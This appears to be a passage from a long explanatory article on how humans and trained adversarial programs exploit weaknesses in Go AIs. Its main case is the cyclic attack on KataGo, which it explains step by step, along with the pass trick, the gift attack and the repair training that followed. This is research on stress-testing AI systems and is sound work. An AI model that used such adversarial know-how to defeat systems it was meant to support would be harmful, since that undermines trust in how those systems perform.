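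Now suppose that the moves of a playout fill these 14 liberties in random order. The group with the last remaining liberty wins the race, because the other group has already run out. Each liberty is equally likely to be last, so

probability that Black wins = 8 / (8 + 6) ≈ 57%

A race that Black is certain to win under correct play therefore looks close to even. If both groups have eight liberties, the same model gives 50%, although whoever moves first wins and should play there at once. Real playouts are less random than the model assumes, but Couëtoux and colleagues show one position of each kind and report that no Monte Carlo program could reliably tell them apart.

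The tree search didn't solve the problem. In the race with eight liberties against six, a person can just compare the two numbers, because the order in which the players fill the liberties makes no difference. The program treats each order as a separate line. If White starts, White can fill six of Black's eight liberties in 20,160 orders and Black can fill White's six in 720, which makes about 14.5 million equivalent sequences.

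Random playouts also gave wrong results for seki, or mutual life. In a typical seki, two opposing groups, neither with two eyes, share their last two liberties. A player who fills one leaves their own group open to capture, so neither player does and both groups live. But a random playout continues until few moves remain, so one side eventually fills a shared liberty and loses a group that should have lived.

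Errors about several groups also compound. If White needs two groups to live, and each is actually safe but dies in 30% of playouts, both survive in only 49% of playouts.

The program also had trouble judging a threat with only one good answer, because it averaged over the opponent's replies. Suppose 19 of 20 possible replies lose. After one playout for each, the threat appears to work 95% of the time. The estimate falls as the search concentrates on the right reply, but a position deep in the tree may never get enough playouts to correct it. Couëtoux and colleagues give this as one reason programs wasted ko threats long before a ko fight began.

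More computing power helped less and less. The program MoGo won 90.5% of games against a copy of itself with half as many playouts when the copy had 1,000 per move, but only 58.5% when the copy had 256,000. Graf, Schaefers and Platzner explain in *On Semeai Detection in Monte-Carlo Go* that judging some groups takes a long line of correct moves, which Monte-Carlo search explores poorly.

### How the errors appeared in real games

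In *Fuego-GB Prototype at the Human machine competition in Barcelona 2010*, Müller (2010) analysed games that his program, Fuego, had just played. In one game on a 13-by-13 board, the amateur Shang-Rong Tsai was leading as White by about 26 points to 18. After more than three million playouts, Fuego still estimated its chance of winning at 60%.

Müller measured who ended up with each point of the board in the playouts, on a scale from −1 (always White) to +1 (always Black). In a capturing race that White had already won, the points scored about −0.2, so White kept them in only about 60% of playouts, close to the 57% in the simple model. Some white stones in another corner were completely safe but scored +0.25, so they usually died in the playouts. Such errors made Fuego overestimate its winning chances, and it lost without taking the risks that might have saved it.

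Müller had already written a fix that greatly improved Fuego's play in seki. He left it out because it made the program slightly weaker overall. This made sense for winning tournaments, but anyone who knew about the weakness could still exploit it.

The professional Chun-Hsun Chou set a trap for Fuego in a 9-by-9 game in Barcelona. By move 36, he knew his position was lost and thought for a long time about how to trick the program. Fuego made the decisive mistake on move 40. Six moves later, after ten million playouts, it still estimated its chance of winning at 67%, but Chou won the capturing race and the game. In 2008, according to computer-go.info, he was losing to MoGo after 11 moves and also escaped with a trick move. Trick moves work against people too, and they weren't a reliable method against these programs, which beat Chou in other games.

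Monte Carlo programs were harder to study than HandTalk because their play was partly random. An opponent who had seen a program blunder couldn't be sure it would repeat the mistake in the same position.

There is some evidence that people learned anyway. At the Taiwan Open in February 2009, six professionals and strong amateurs played more than one game against MoGo, and a seventh played one. In five of these matches each side won at least once, with four ending 1–1 and one ending 3–1. In all five, the human lost the first game and won the rest. If the order of the results were random, the chance of this would be 1 in 64. However, someone noticed the pattern only after the games, and the players may have changed colours between games, which matters a lot on a small board.

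### Huang and Müller's test positions

In 2012 Müller and Aja Huang made a test set for the 9-by-9 board, with 20 seki positions and 15 in which a player had two safe groups. Aja Huang reported that Fuego, Pachi, Many Faces and the older program GNU Go all failed in many cases. Another program, Crazy Stone, chose the right move in many of the seki positions but rarely estimated correctly who was winning. Luck therefore probably played a part in its moves, which checking the moves alone would not have shown.

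In a test set like this, the right answers are known and every program is tested on the same problems. A researcher can also change one detail, such as the number of liberties, to see what causes an error. Husna and Müller (2024) later applied the same idea to KataGo, using endgame puzzles that another program could solve exactly, some of them more than 60 moves long.

But a test position doesn't show that a player can reach it in a real game. Seki and safe groups do arise in ordinary play, and both appeared in a game that Fuego lost in Barcelona to Ping-Chiang Chou, Chun-Hsun's brother. Fuego's estimate of its winning chances stayed near 50% and even rose after one of Ping-Chiang's groups had lived in seki. Ping-Chiang had told Müller that he had played many games against Fuego, so he may have known about the weakness. To show that he could exploit it, however, he would have had to reach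 such positions regularly from the start of a game.

Li-Cheng Lan and colleagues gave KataGo altered positions that are further from real play, because no opponent could force them. Wang and colleagues add that an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

### John Tromp's wager

In 1997 the software developer Darren Cook asked Go programmers and others when a program would reach 1 dan. John Tromp, a Dutch 1-kyu player, thought their answers were too optimistic and bet Cook $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. They settled the bet in London in December 2010 with a match of up to seven games, and Tromp, by then 2 dan, beat a Monte Carlo version of Many Faces 4–0.

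A player with an even chance in each game would win the first four one time in 16, so Tromp was probably the stronger player under those conditions. But he felt that the games were closer than the score, according to the British Go Association's *London Open 2010*. Before the match, computer-go.info predicted that training games would help the human side, since the program would learn nothing from them.

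A commenter in the forum thread *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010) expected Many Faces to play wildly once Tromp had a clear lead. Monte Carlo programs commonly did this because they maximised the chance of winning and ignored the margin. When almost every playout was a loss, the best-scoring move was often one that worked only if the opponent blundered. Such moves made a lead easier to keep, but Tromp first had to gain one.

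Tromp played a rerun in January 2012, apparently without a new stake, against the stronger program Zen, which had reached 4 to 5 dan on the online server KGS (*John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun*, American Go E-Journal, 2012). Zen won 3–1. Tromp won the first game after Zen wasted a big lead on moves in unimportant parts of the board, according to gogameguru in *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet*. The same commenter had expected a series to favour the human, who could learn the program's weaknesses, and suggested that Tromp may have been tired from playing in the evenings.

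Zen was probably a rank or two stronger than Tromp, which is enough to explain the result. The two matches are good evidence of when programs overtook a 2-dan amateur, but they don't show whether Tromp had found a weakness he could use repeatedly.

### Lee Sedol's fourth game

By March 2016 AlphaGo combined tree search and playouts with neural networks that proposed moves and estimated who would win. In his one win against it, Lee Sedol tried a more extreme plan than in the earlier games. As White, he took territory around the edges and let AlphaGo build a large area in the centre. The result depended on whether he could break into that area.

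On move 78 Lee placed a stone between two of AlphaGo's. DeepMind later said AlphaGo's network had given this move a probability of about one in 10,000, so the search had probably explored its consequences very little. AlphaGo answered badly on the next move, but its estimate of its chances of winning stayed at around 70% for about eight more moves before collapsing. It then played several pointless moves and eventually resigned.

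Lee's win over AlphaGo has some features of an exploit. He made the result depend on one complicated fight, where AlphaGo's skill at protecting small leads mattered less. He then won with a move that AlphaGo would hardly ever have tried in his place. But he found the move by studying that position and had no known weakness to aim for. Later analysis suggested that AlphaGo could have refuted the move, though a strong human might also have missed the refutation.

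His win is good evidence that AlphaGo could badly misjudge a fight. It is weak evidence that a person could regularly make it do so, because outsiders couldn't play the same version of AlphaGo to see whether the plan worked again.

### Ladders, liberties and mirror Go

The public could study Leela Zero, a volunteer project begun in 2017, and Facebook's ELF OpenGo, released in 2018. Both became extremely strong through self-play, with almost no hand-written knowledge of Go, but they still misread ladders, which beginners learn to follow in their first weeks. ELF OpenGo's developers found that it learned ladders late in training and never fully mastered them.

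Ladders are difficult for these programs because one distant stone can decide the result dozens of moves later. Suppose a ladder takes 40 more moves, and the search gives the correct next move 80% of its visits at each step. Of 1,600 visits, only about 0.2 would reach the end on average. If the correct move got 90% each time, about 24 would. Spending even a small share of visits on other moves at each step can therefore keep the search from seeing the outcome, which a person can find by tracing the ladder's diagonal across the board.

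MoGo made a ladder error as early as September 2008, in a game against the professional Myungwan Kim. It chased Kim's stones in a ladder from move 39 to move 73, although they had an extra liberty and could escape. According to computer-go.info, this made the game very easy for Kim.

KataGo's programmer, David Wu, largely fixed the problem with hand-written code that works out which stones a ladder would capture and marks them in the network's input. Wang and colleagues say that changes like this protected KataGo from some weaknesses already known in neural Go programs.

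Networks could also miscount the liberties of a long group. Each layer of a typical Go network combines information from nearby points, so combining information from the two ends of a chain that winds across the board takes many layers. KataGo's input marks groups with one, two or three liberties, but the network has to compute larger numbers itself. Ring-shaped groups later exposed a much more serious failure.

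Some standard corner openings, such as the flying dagger, caused trouble for Go programs because they branch into many long fights, in which one move that self-play rarely tries can change the result. Wu started some of KataGo's training games from flying dagger positions so that the network would train on the neglected moves.

These weaknesses differ in how easily a player can bring them about. Ladders come up in many games, and a player can often offer one, but this works only if the program chases or runs when it shouldn't. Creating a long group with misleading liberties depends far more on the program's moves. A player can start the flying dagger, but the program can play a simpler variation.

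Mirror Go is the easiest to force. White answers each black move by playing the point directly opposite it through the centre of the board. Anyone can do this from the first move without being good at Go. If the symmetry lasted to the end, White would win because of komi. Programs seldom meet such an opponent in self-play, so a network may not learn to prepare for the moment when the centre decides the game.

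KataGo has an optional hand-written rule that detects a mirroring opponent and adjusts its play. Even without this rule, a program playing Black can break the symmetry by playing in the centre, and White then has to win the fights there against a much stronger player. A human can therefore reliably use mirror Go to reach an unfamiliar game, but can't count on winning it.

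## Amateurs beating top Go programs by hand with the cyclic attack

The plan that Pelrine used against KataGo came from a computer. Wang and colleagues trained a program on games against a frozen copy of KataGo and let it query KataGo's network to predict its replies. The program started by playing at random against weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger version each time it won often enough. Their first program found the early-passing trick. After they blocked that trick, a second program learned to capture large ring-shaped groups, a method now known as the cyclic attack.

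The second program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits a move, a setting at which KataGo plays far better than the best professionals. KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games at ten million visits a move, which take over an hour even on a high-end home computer. Training the attacking program took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists the scores of 20 of the program's wins, and 18 were by more than 100 points.

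### How a player carries it out

A ring is a group of stones that forms a closed loop around some enemy stones. It can be captured like any other group, but KataGo's network tends to rate rings as safe, so the program often fails to defend them.

The player starts with a small group in an area the program is likely to dominate. This group has to outlast the ring the program will form around it. Making two eyes is the surest way to do this, but having enough liberties to win a capturing race also works.

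The program then surrounds the inner group, as a strong human might. If its stones don't quite join up, the player has to make connecting them worthwhile. In Pelrine's win over KataGo at 100,000 visits, he had arranged the stones by move 95 so that completing the ring was the program's best move.

Next the player surrounds the ring from outside. The outer wall can be loose at first, and the player builds it gradually while also playing elsewhere. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo ignores many of these moves because it is already strong in that part of the board.

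The moves elsewhere matter because the capture has to be big enough to win the game. Under Chinese-style scoring, each point of the board that changes hands shifts the margin by two, since one side loses it and the other gains it. If the ring and the area around it cover 40 points, capturing them shifts the margin by 80, so a player who was 90 points behind would still lose.

In the last step, the player has to make the ring impossible to save before the program detects the danger. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of such a game, and often doesn't show that it is losing until one move before the capture. This delay gives the player time to repair the outer wall, but an ordinary safe move by the program can still save the ring by accident.

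The cyclic attack also needs enough room on the board. Wang and colleagues tested their program on boards from 7 by 7 upwards, and it built rings and won only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

### One game move by move

Wang and colleagues analyse a game in which their program, playing White, beat KataGo at 1,600 visits. White's opening was so poor that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. A strong human playing Black would also have had a large advantage from there.

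On move 20 White began making a small group in one quarter of the board, using a shape that is normally dead. Elsewhere it played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, which gave KataGo the rest of the centre. On move 74 White started using its apparently dead stones to set up an encirclement. Over more than 100 moves, it led KataGo to form a ring in the top left and slowly closed in on that ring.

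KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before White's move 189, and would then have won by a huge margin. Wang and colleagues think that even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found one of the saving moves. After move 189, KataGo could no longer save the ring, although the game went on for another 109 moves.

### Pelrine's results

Pelrine is a strong amateur and a member of the research team. *Human games*, another page on the team's website, says that he studied the trained program's games beforehand and played his own without help from a computer.

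Most of his games were against JBXKata005, which someone outside the team had built from KataGo. It was ranked 9 dan on the online server KGS and was the strongest program available to play there. The record of 14 wins in 15 games is consistent with a true win rate from about 68% to almost 100%.

Pelrine's trap worked in all 15 games. In the one game he lost, he captured the ring, but JBXKata005 had enough points elsewhere to win.

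Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones. A professional with nine extra stones would beat any human or program almost every time. If the two stones that Shin received were worth about 17 points, Pelrine started the nine-stone game at least 75 points behind. He also had to place his inner group where the program's stones already surrounded it. By move 141 he had encircled the ring. His wall had so many weaknesses that the program could easily have lived inside it or captured key stones, but it did neither.

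The table shows how four of his wins developed, using positions that Wang and colleagues selected.

| Opponent | Inner group or outline of the ring in place | Ring surrounded | Program resigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | move 36 | move 122 | move 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | move 61 | move 156 | move 199 |
| JBXKata005, even game | move 41 | move 133 | move 237 |
| JBXKata005, nine stones | move 38 | move 141 | move 227 |

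After Pelrine surrounded its ring of stones, each program had between about 20 and 50 turns to save it. In the even game against JBXKata005, the program had 28 turns before the ring was beyond saving, which it was by move 189.

The wins at 100,000 visits show that the attack can work against far more search than KataGo needs to beat professionals, but single games don't give a success rate. Another test makes these wins plausible. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had made the losing move against an earlier version of their program. KataGo preferred a winning move in five of the ten with 100,000 visits and in eight with 500,000. More search makes the attack harder, but a person can still succeed.

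In his 100,000-visit game, Pelrine also played a newer KataGo network than the one the trained program had learned to beat, so he hadn't simply memorised moves that worked against one version. David Wu, KataGo's programmer, had trained the newer network for a tournament, and it was probably at least as strong as the older one.

Pelrine's results against Leela Zero support this. He won six of nine games when it used 4,096 visits, which fits a true win rate of roughly 30% to 93%. The trained program won only eight of 132 games against Leela Zero, or 6%. A player with a 6% chance per game would win at least six of nine less than once in 250,000 tries. Part of the difference may come from the settings, since Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits against the trained program. But that program also predicted Leela Zero's replies as if it were playing KataGo, while Pelrine could adjust his plan to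 the moves he saw.

### Other players and programs

Other people have since used the cyclic attack by hand. Wang and colleagues list successes against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Tencent's FineArt, and Sai, a descendant of Leela Zero. The list is good evidence that the weakness is widespread, but it doesn't count failed attempts, so it is hard to judge how reliably people can exploit it.

Even an average club player may be able to win with the cyclic attack. In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a participant mentions a 5-kyu player who had reported a successful attempt two months earlier. This is one game by one player, and we don't know how often they tried.

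Wu wrote in the same thread that the weakness was discovered in 2020 or 2021. He had tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thought, MiniGo at the time, and they all misjudged ring-shaped groups in the same way. Yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness in games before their work. The trained program's games showed how to get KataGo to build the ring, and a person could copy the method.

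Amateurs could not have beaten KataGo just by playing strangely. Wang and colleagues wrote simple scripts that played at random, stayed near the edge, moved round the board in a spiral or mirrored KataGo's moves across a diagonal. The edge script won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search, but none of the scripts did well once KataGo used at least four visits per move.

### A novice beats the program that beats KataGo

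The program that found the attack is very weak at ordinary Go. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice player, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. The team then made it available for a month on KGS, where it played more than 2,300 games. The server ranked it at about 17 kyu, 25 ranks below JBXKata005.

With these games, the results form a loop in which Tony Wang beats the trained program, the trained program beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and any professional would beat Tony Wang.

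People did have one advantage against the trained program, because it predicted their replies as if they were KataGo playing with a single visit. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped the program much, because its attack often failed even against other versions of KataGo.

In a similar loop, Pelrine beats KataGo with the cyclic attack, KataGo beats top professionals, and they would normally beat him. But unlike the trained program, Pelrine is good at Go, which probably helps him finish the attack. Wang and colleagues studied ten of the trained program's losses and found a ring, or one with a single stone missing, in every game. In four of them, the program missed a chance to capture the ring. In the other six, KataGo broke out, usually with moves it might have played anyway to protect its lead.

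### Shin's plan in 2026

Shin Jin-seo, the best human player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 without using a trap. Efimenko (2026), in *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, a course on the match, says the two-stone head start and time limits were meant to give both sides roughly equal chances.

According to 강 (2026), *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'*, Shin lost the first game badly after an unexpected early move by KataGo. In the second game, he chose the flying dagger, a long opening that had once caused trouble for Go programs. He used it to keep the game simple, use up space and protect his lead.

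The plan worked in the opening, but KataGo attacked in the middle of the game. Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he was losing. He recovered, made no mistakes in the endgame and won by 4.5 points after almost five hours.

In the third game, 凤凰网 reports, KataGo abandoned the opening it had used in the first two. Shin stuck to his announced strategy of avoiding fights and taking secure territory. At move 80 he began an attack, but used it to build a large framework from the top of the board into the centre, which he then turned into territory. There was no major battle. With the result almost certain, he kept counting the score and playing safe moves until the end.

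According to the same report, Shin started that game 18.5 points ahead. He won by 11.5, so KataGo gained seven points over 221 moves. If he started the second game with the same lead, KataGo gained 14 points in it. Shin won by keeping part of his starting lead, unlike Pelrine, who won from far behind when a whole group died at once.

When a Go program leaves one of its unsettled groups alone, a human opponent can be almost certain that it has an answer ready, according to 羊城晚报. This is a sensible assumption in normal play and a good reason to avoid fights. A player using the cyclic attack against KataGo has to assume instead that the program has left its ring alone because it has misjudged the ring.

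It is unclear from the press reports which KataGo network Shin faced. 강's description of KataGo as the highest-specification Go AI in existence doesn't identify the version. KataGo's main training run had included cyclic positions for more than three years by then, so a recent network from that run would have trained on them. Shin's wins don't test whether this training worked, because nothing in the accounts of his games resembles a cyclic attack. One online commenter who raised the possibility also saw no sign of it.

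Pelrine beat KataGo without a head start more than three years before Shin's win, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat it. 천 (2026) makes a narrower claim in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, which is easier to defend.

### Whether it still works on repaired networks

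In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's training games to start from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. He had picked the positions by hand from the trained program's games. Online players then found other kinds of ring that fooled KataGo, and Wu added those too, eventually raising the share to a few tenths of a percent.

Soon after Pelrine's results became public, Wu wrote that the latest network had improved a lot but was "probably still quite exploitable". It could now judge rings correctly when they were close to capture, but not many moves earlier. This kind of learning works backwards from the final positions. Once a network judges those correctly, a search that starts a few moves earlier can reach them and find the right answer. The next network learns from that search, and the process repeats from earlier positions. In the meantime, Wu thought, a player could still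 succeed by making sure the ring was beyond saving long before its capture.

By May 2023 the original attack program had become almost useless against KataGo, losing all 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits a move. But Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired networks, and it began winning again with a slightly different cyclic attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues did the same with later networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They also did their own repair training, alternating nine times between training a defender and training an attacker.

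The table gives the results for attacking programs only. The researchers trained a new version of the attacker for each repaired network.

| Network under attack | Visits | Games won by the attacking program |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before the repairs | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
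| Tseng and colleagues' defender, after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |

The repairs made the attack harder but didn't remove the weakness. The rows don't show a steady trend, because they differ in how much the attackers had trained and how much the programs searched.

These percentages are a poor guide to a person's chances. A trained attack program can play thousands of games against a new network until it finds a kind of ring that the network still misjudges. A person might have to find it in a few dozen games, or learn it from the program's game records as Pelrine did.

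Some direct evidence suggests that people can still do this. Tseng and colleagues report that a human expert can replicate the attacks their programs found on KataGo's December 2023 and May 2024 networks. In one of these attacks, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason; the others are cyclic. The new cyclic attacks vary in the size and shape of the ring and of the group inside it, but Tseng and colleagues say that, to a human, these differences are subtle and have little effect on how hard the ring is to defend. Someone who knows the original attack should therefore find the new versions fairly easy to learn.

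The evidence that the attack works against the networks of 2026 is weaker. In August 2026, Ke Jie said that people can beat the best programs by finding a bug. His remark suggests that some players think this is still possible, but it isn't a record of games.

A repeat of Pelrine's test would be much more informative if the network and the number of visits were fixed in advance and every game were counted. Even 15 games would be enough to tell a reliable attack from one that works occasionally. A player who wins 90% of the time would have a more than 99% chance of winning at least ten of the 15, while one who wins 30% of the time would have a less than 1% chance.

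## Exploits a person can carry out and exploits that need a machine

Pelrine and the trained program both beat KataGo by capturing rings, but they chose their moves very differently. The program ran KataGo's own network about 300 times before each move to predict the replies. Pelrine had only the board and what he remembered of the program's games. He later tried to copy other exploits that programs had found, and some were much harder to play by hand. Four questions help explain why:

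- Can someone state the plan in a few sentences?
- Does it survive inexact moves?
- Can a person carry it out at human speed without querying the program?
- Does it work on other programs?

An exploit can rank high on one of these scales and low on another. For example, local best response, the calculation that won so much from poker programs, can be described in a few sentences, but nobody could use it at a table because it requires looking up the program's exact strategy after every action.

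| Exploit | Short plan? | Survives inexact moves? | Playable by hand? | Works on other programs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic attack | Yes | Yes, though less so against repaired networks | Yes, even against deep search | Yes, on several |
| Pass trick | Yes | Yes, if the program doesn't search | Probably, if the program doesn't search | Only under computer scoring |
| Gift attack | Yes | Only if the program hardly searches | One win, at one visit | No wins against two other networks |
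| Edge or spiral play | Yes | Edge play does, since its moves are random | Yes, but it rarely wins once the program searches | Edge play beat an older KataGo network |
| Two added stones | No | No, a computer picks the exact moves | No | Unclear |

### The pass trick and simple scripts

In the pass trick, the attacking program takes one corner and leaves scattered stones in the rest of the board. KataGo evaluates the game as won and passes too early. Under computer scoring, the scattered stones can keep KataGo's huge territory from counting.

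Wang and colleagues looked at 250 games in which KataGo played without search, and it passed and lost in 247 of them. After its last move, KataGo predicted on average that it would win by 134.5 points, but one move later it lost by an average of 86. The attacker's much smaller network predicted the results almost perfectly, so neural networks can learn to evaluate such positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's predictions were wrong because these positions look so unlike the games it had trained on.

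The trick takes very little skill against some networks. An older KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to two scripts, one that played random moves and one that played random moves near the edge. Against the 2022 network, the edge script almost never won as Black, because its wins usually depended on the few points White gets for moving second. The trained attacker won with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

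A little search was enough to stop the pass trick. The trained attacker's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used eight visits a move, and the attacker couldn't beat KataGo at 32 visits or more. Simulating KataGo's search before each move raised the attacker's win rate to 88% at eight visits, but it won only 8% of games at 16 visits. A person could probably use the trick against KataGo without search, but there would be little point in trying it at the settings people normally play against.

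The ban on early passing that stopped the trick also created a new weakness. In a seki, where both sides' stones live only as long as neither player moves there, the right move may be to pass. The patched KataGo couldn't pass, so it filled one of its own last liberties and lost the stones. In one position, the unpatched version passed and won by 8.5 points, while the patched version lost by 25.5. Another attacking program learned to set up these positions regularly, but it lost to the unpatched KataGo.

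### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack by training a program against KataGo's network of December 2023. The attacker leaves a group inside KataGo's territory that should die because it has only one eye. KataGo then plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two stones. Normally KataGo could take one back, but here that would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which the rules forbid. The attacker's group gets its second eye and lives.

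It is unclear why KataGo makes this gift, because its input marks moves that would illegally repeat a position, and the gift wouldn't help even if repetition were allowed. The attacking program won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, where KataGo plays well above human level, but the attacker's win rate fell sharply beyond about 1,000 visits.

Pelrine learned the plan from the program's games and used it to beat KataGo, which was playing at one visit per move. According to *Positional adversarial training*, he prepared three places where KataGo might give stones away. He turned down the first gift because KataGo could have used a threat elsewhere to avoid repeating the position. Gifts on moves 193 and 215 then saved two of his groups, and KataGo resigned soon afterwards.

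His attempts at 256 and 512 visits all failed. He could still set up the right shapes and keep the rest of the board stable, but KataGo didn't offer the stones. Tseng and colleagues think the exploit is difficult because KataGo has to consider the gift the best move on the board without reading the few moves that refute it. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo plays those instead. If there are none, its search stays near the gift and finds the problem. More search makes it harder to avoid both outcomes, and a person can't see how KataGo is dividing its visits.

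Anyone who knows Go can understand the gift attack, but carrying it out at normal settings seems to need a machine's precision. The attack is also very specific to its target. The attacking program won no games against the 2022 KataGo network or a Go program of a different design, even when these opponents used only four visits. KataGo's programmer, David Wu, found that older KataGo networks also misjudge positions from the attacking program's games. The weakness may therefore be more common than these results suggest, and the attacking program may be unable to reach such positions against other opponents.

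### Positions that no opponent can set up

Li-Cheng Lan and colleagues used a computer to choose the two moves they added to KataGo's game record. At 800 visits, the extra stones barely changed KataGo's estimate of who was winning, but they could make it play badly when it used fewer than 50 visits. Neither a person nor a trained program can carry out this exploit in a real game, because no opponent can force the altered record.

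Wang and colleagues built a position by hand that is equally artificial but much easier to understand. Black has several separate columns of stones and needs to join them to surround a large white group on the right. Black can join each pair of neighbouring columns at either of two points. If White takes one, Black takes the other, and if White plays elsewhere, Black joins any pair. Black always wins this way, yet KataGo lost 40% of games as Black against a copy of itself.

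Wang and colleagues think KataGo loses because it has to follow the rule many times without a mistake. If the plan took 20 correct replies, a 2.5% chance of missing each one would lose KataGo 40% of games. A beginner who knew the rule would never miss one. The position is useful evidence that KataGo is weak at carrying out long, simple plans, but nothing like it would come up in a real game.

### Copying the newer cyclic attacks

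The program that learned the cyclic attack had used other methods earlier in its training, though Wang and colleagues found no consistent plan in its first wins. Later it surrounded large groups that were short of liberties and left many single stones for KataGo to capture, which worked only if KataGo didn't search. It then began using the cyclic attack, but it didn't regularly beat KataGo when KataGo used a lot of search until near the end of training, when it had learned to set the trap further ahead.

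Wang and colleagues measured this change by comparing 25 wins by an earlier version of the attacking program, against KataGo at 1,600 visits, with 25 wins by the final version, against KataGo at ten million. They counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to save the ring and the capture. The average rose from 6.4 to 8.4. In five positions from games at a million visits, KataGo didn't find a saving move even with a billion visits.

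After KataGo's repairs, Pelrine tried two newer cyclic attacks, both against the December 2023 network. With the first, he needed more than 20 attempts to beat KataGo playing at 512 visits. He copied the shape of the inner group and surrounded the ring, but KataGo kept responding in time. In the game he won, he added his own threat to cut off and capture a string of stones attached to the ring, using moves that also filled some of the ring's liberties. KataGo gave up the string but didn't use its next move to save the ring.

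The other attack used a larger ring. Pelrine succeeded with it on his third attempt, although KataGo was using 4,096 visits. Making a ring bigger is a simple goal, and small differences in its shape seemed to matter less. Across both attacks, he won two of more than 23 games, a much lower rate than his earlier 14 of 15, but he was still learning the attacks and used the early attempts to work out how to carry them out.

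Researchers have asked a similar question about image recognition. Adversarial images are pictures designed or altered so that a program misidentifies them, for instance by labeling a meaningless pattern an armadillo. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess the program's answer from a set of labels. Across eight experiments with five collections of images, people chose the program's label more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition may be a surprisingly good guide to a program's mistakes.

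Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers disputed this in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). After reanalysing the data and running five more experiments, they found that the agreement was much weaker and depended on which images and labels the experimenters chose. For some well-known kinds of adversarial image, people did no better than chance.

The critics' point matters here because picking a label from a list is much easier than creating an image that fools a program. Pelrine's wins are stronger evidence of understanding because he had to carry out the exploit himself against an opponent that could respond. The gift attack is a good reason to distinguish understanding an exploit from being able to use it, since he understood the attack well enough to explain it but couldn't make it work at 256 visits.

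### Pelrine and the trained program against Leela Zero

Games against Leela Zero, which the trained program had never played before, give the best comparison of how well a person and a machine can transfer the same exploit to another program. The results come from Wang and colleagues and from *Human games*.

| Attacker | Leela Zero's visits per move | Wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
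| Pelrine | 4,096 | 6 of 9 | 67% | 30% to 93% |
| Trained program | up to 40,000 | 8 of 132 | 6% | 3% to 12% |

The intervals are far apart, but Leela Zero searched up to ten times as much against the trained program. Results from another cyclic attacker that Tseng and colleagues trained give an estimate of how much this mattered. That attacker beat the December 2023 KataGo network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, so 16 times as much search cut its odds of winning to about a fifth. If the extra search hurt the trained program as much against Leela Zero, the program would have won about 25% of its games at 4,096 visits. A player with that chance per game would win at least six of nine about 1% of the time. The correction is rough and comes from a different program, but it suggests that search doesn't explain the whole gap.

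Much of the rest probably arises because the trained program uses KataGo's network to predict each reply. Bad predictions made it lose some games even against KataGo. It lost nine of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, and in five of those losses it had trapped the ring and then let it escape. When Wang and colleagues had it simulate KataGo's search in those five positions, it found the winning move every time, though in one case the simulation needed 100,000 visits.

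The program also adapted closely to whichever network it trained against. Further training against a repaired KataGo network reduced its win rate against the original one from 97% to 56%. Earlier in its training, it had become worse at beating a very old and weak KataGo network. Wang and colleagues suspect that the old network made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead and that some of them happened to save its stones, not that it was any better at recognizing the traps.

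A person who understands the cyclic attack can carry it out without predicting each reply. If Leela Zero didn't close the ring where Pelrine expected, he could play moves that led it to close the ring somewhere else. He is also a far better Go player than the trained program, so comparing their results can't show how much each advantage contributed. A weak player who had learned the plan would make a better test, as would a trained program that queried Leela Zero's own network.

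Some machine-made attacks work against networks they were not trained against. Tseng and colleagues retrained the original attacker against a series of networks they had repaired, and the final version won 36% of games against the December 2023 KataGo network at 4,096 visits. But the attacker trained against that KataGo network won only 5% against their final repaired network, even at 256 visits. The first result is probably further evidence that the programs share a weakness. The second suggests that a machine may learn only a narrow way of exploiting it.

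### Why KataGo misjudges rings

The strongest evidence that the ring itself causes the mistake comes from pairs of almost identical positions. Wang and colleagues made one pair by taking a position from one of Pelrine's games and changing the colour of a single stone. This broke the ring but changed the score by at most one point and didn't affect the best move or which groups were alive. Many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions completely differently.

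Tseng and colleagues got a similar result with a different program on an 11-by-11 board. Black was winning, but the program gave White an average 79.9% chance of winning at 512 visits. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 1.7%. These pairs of positions are a good test because they are otherwise almost identical. However, KataGo also misjudges some rings with one stone missing, so the pairs don't fully explain the errors.

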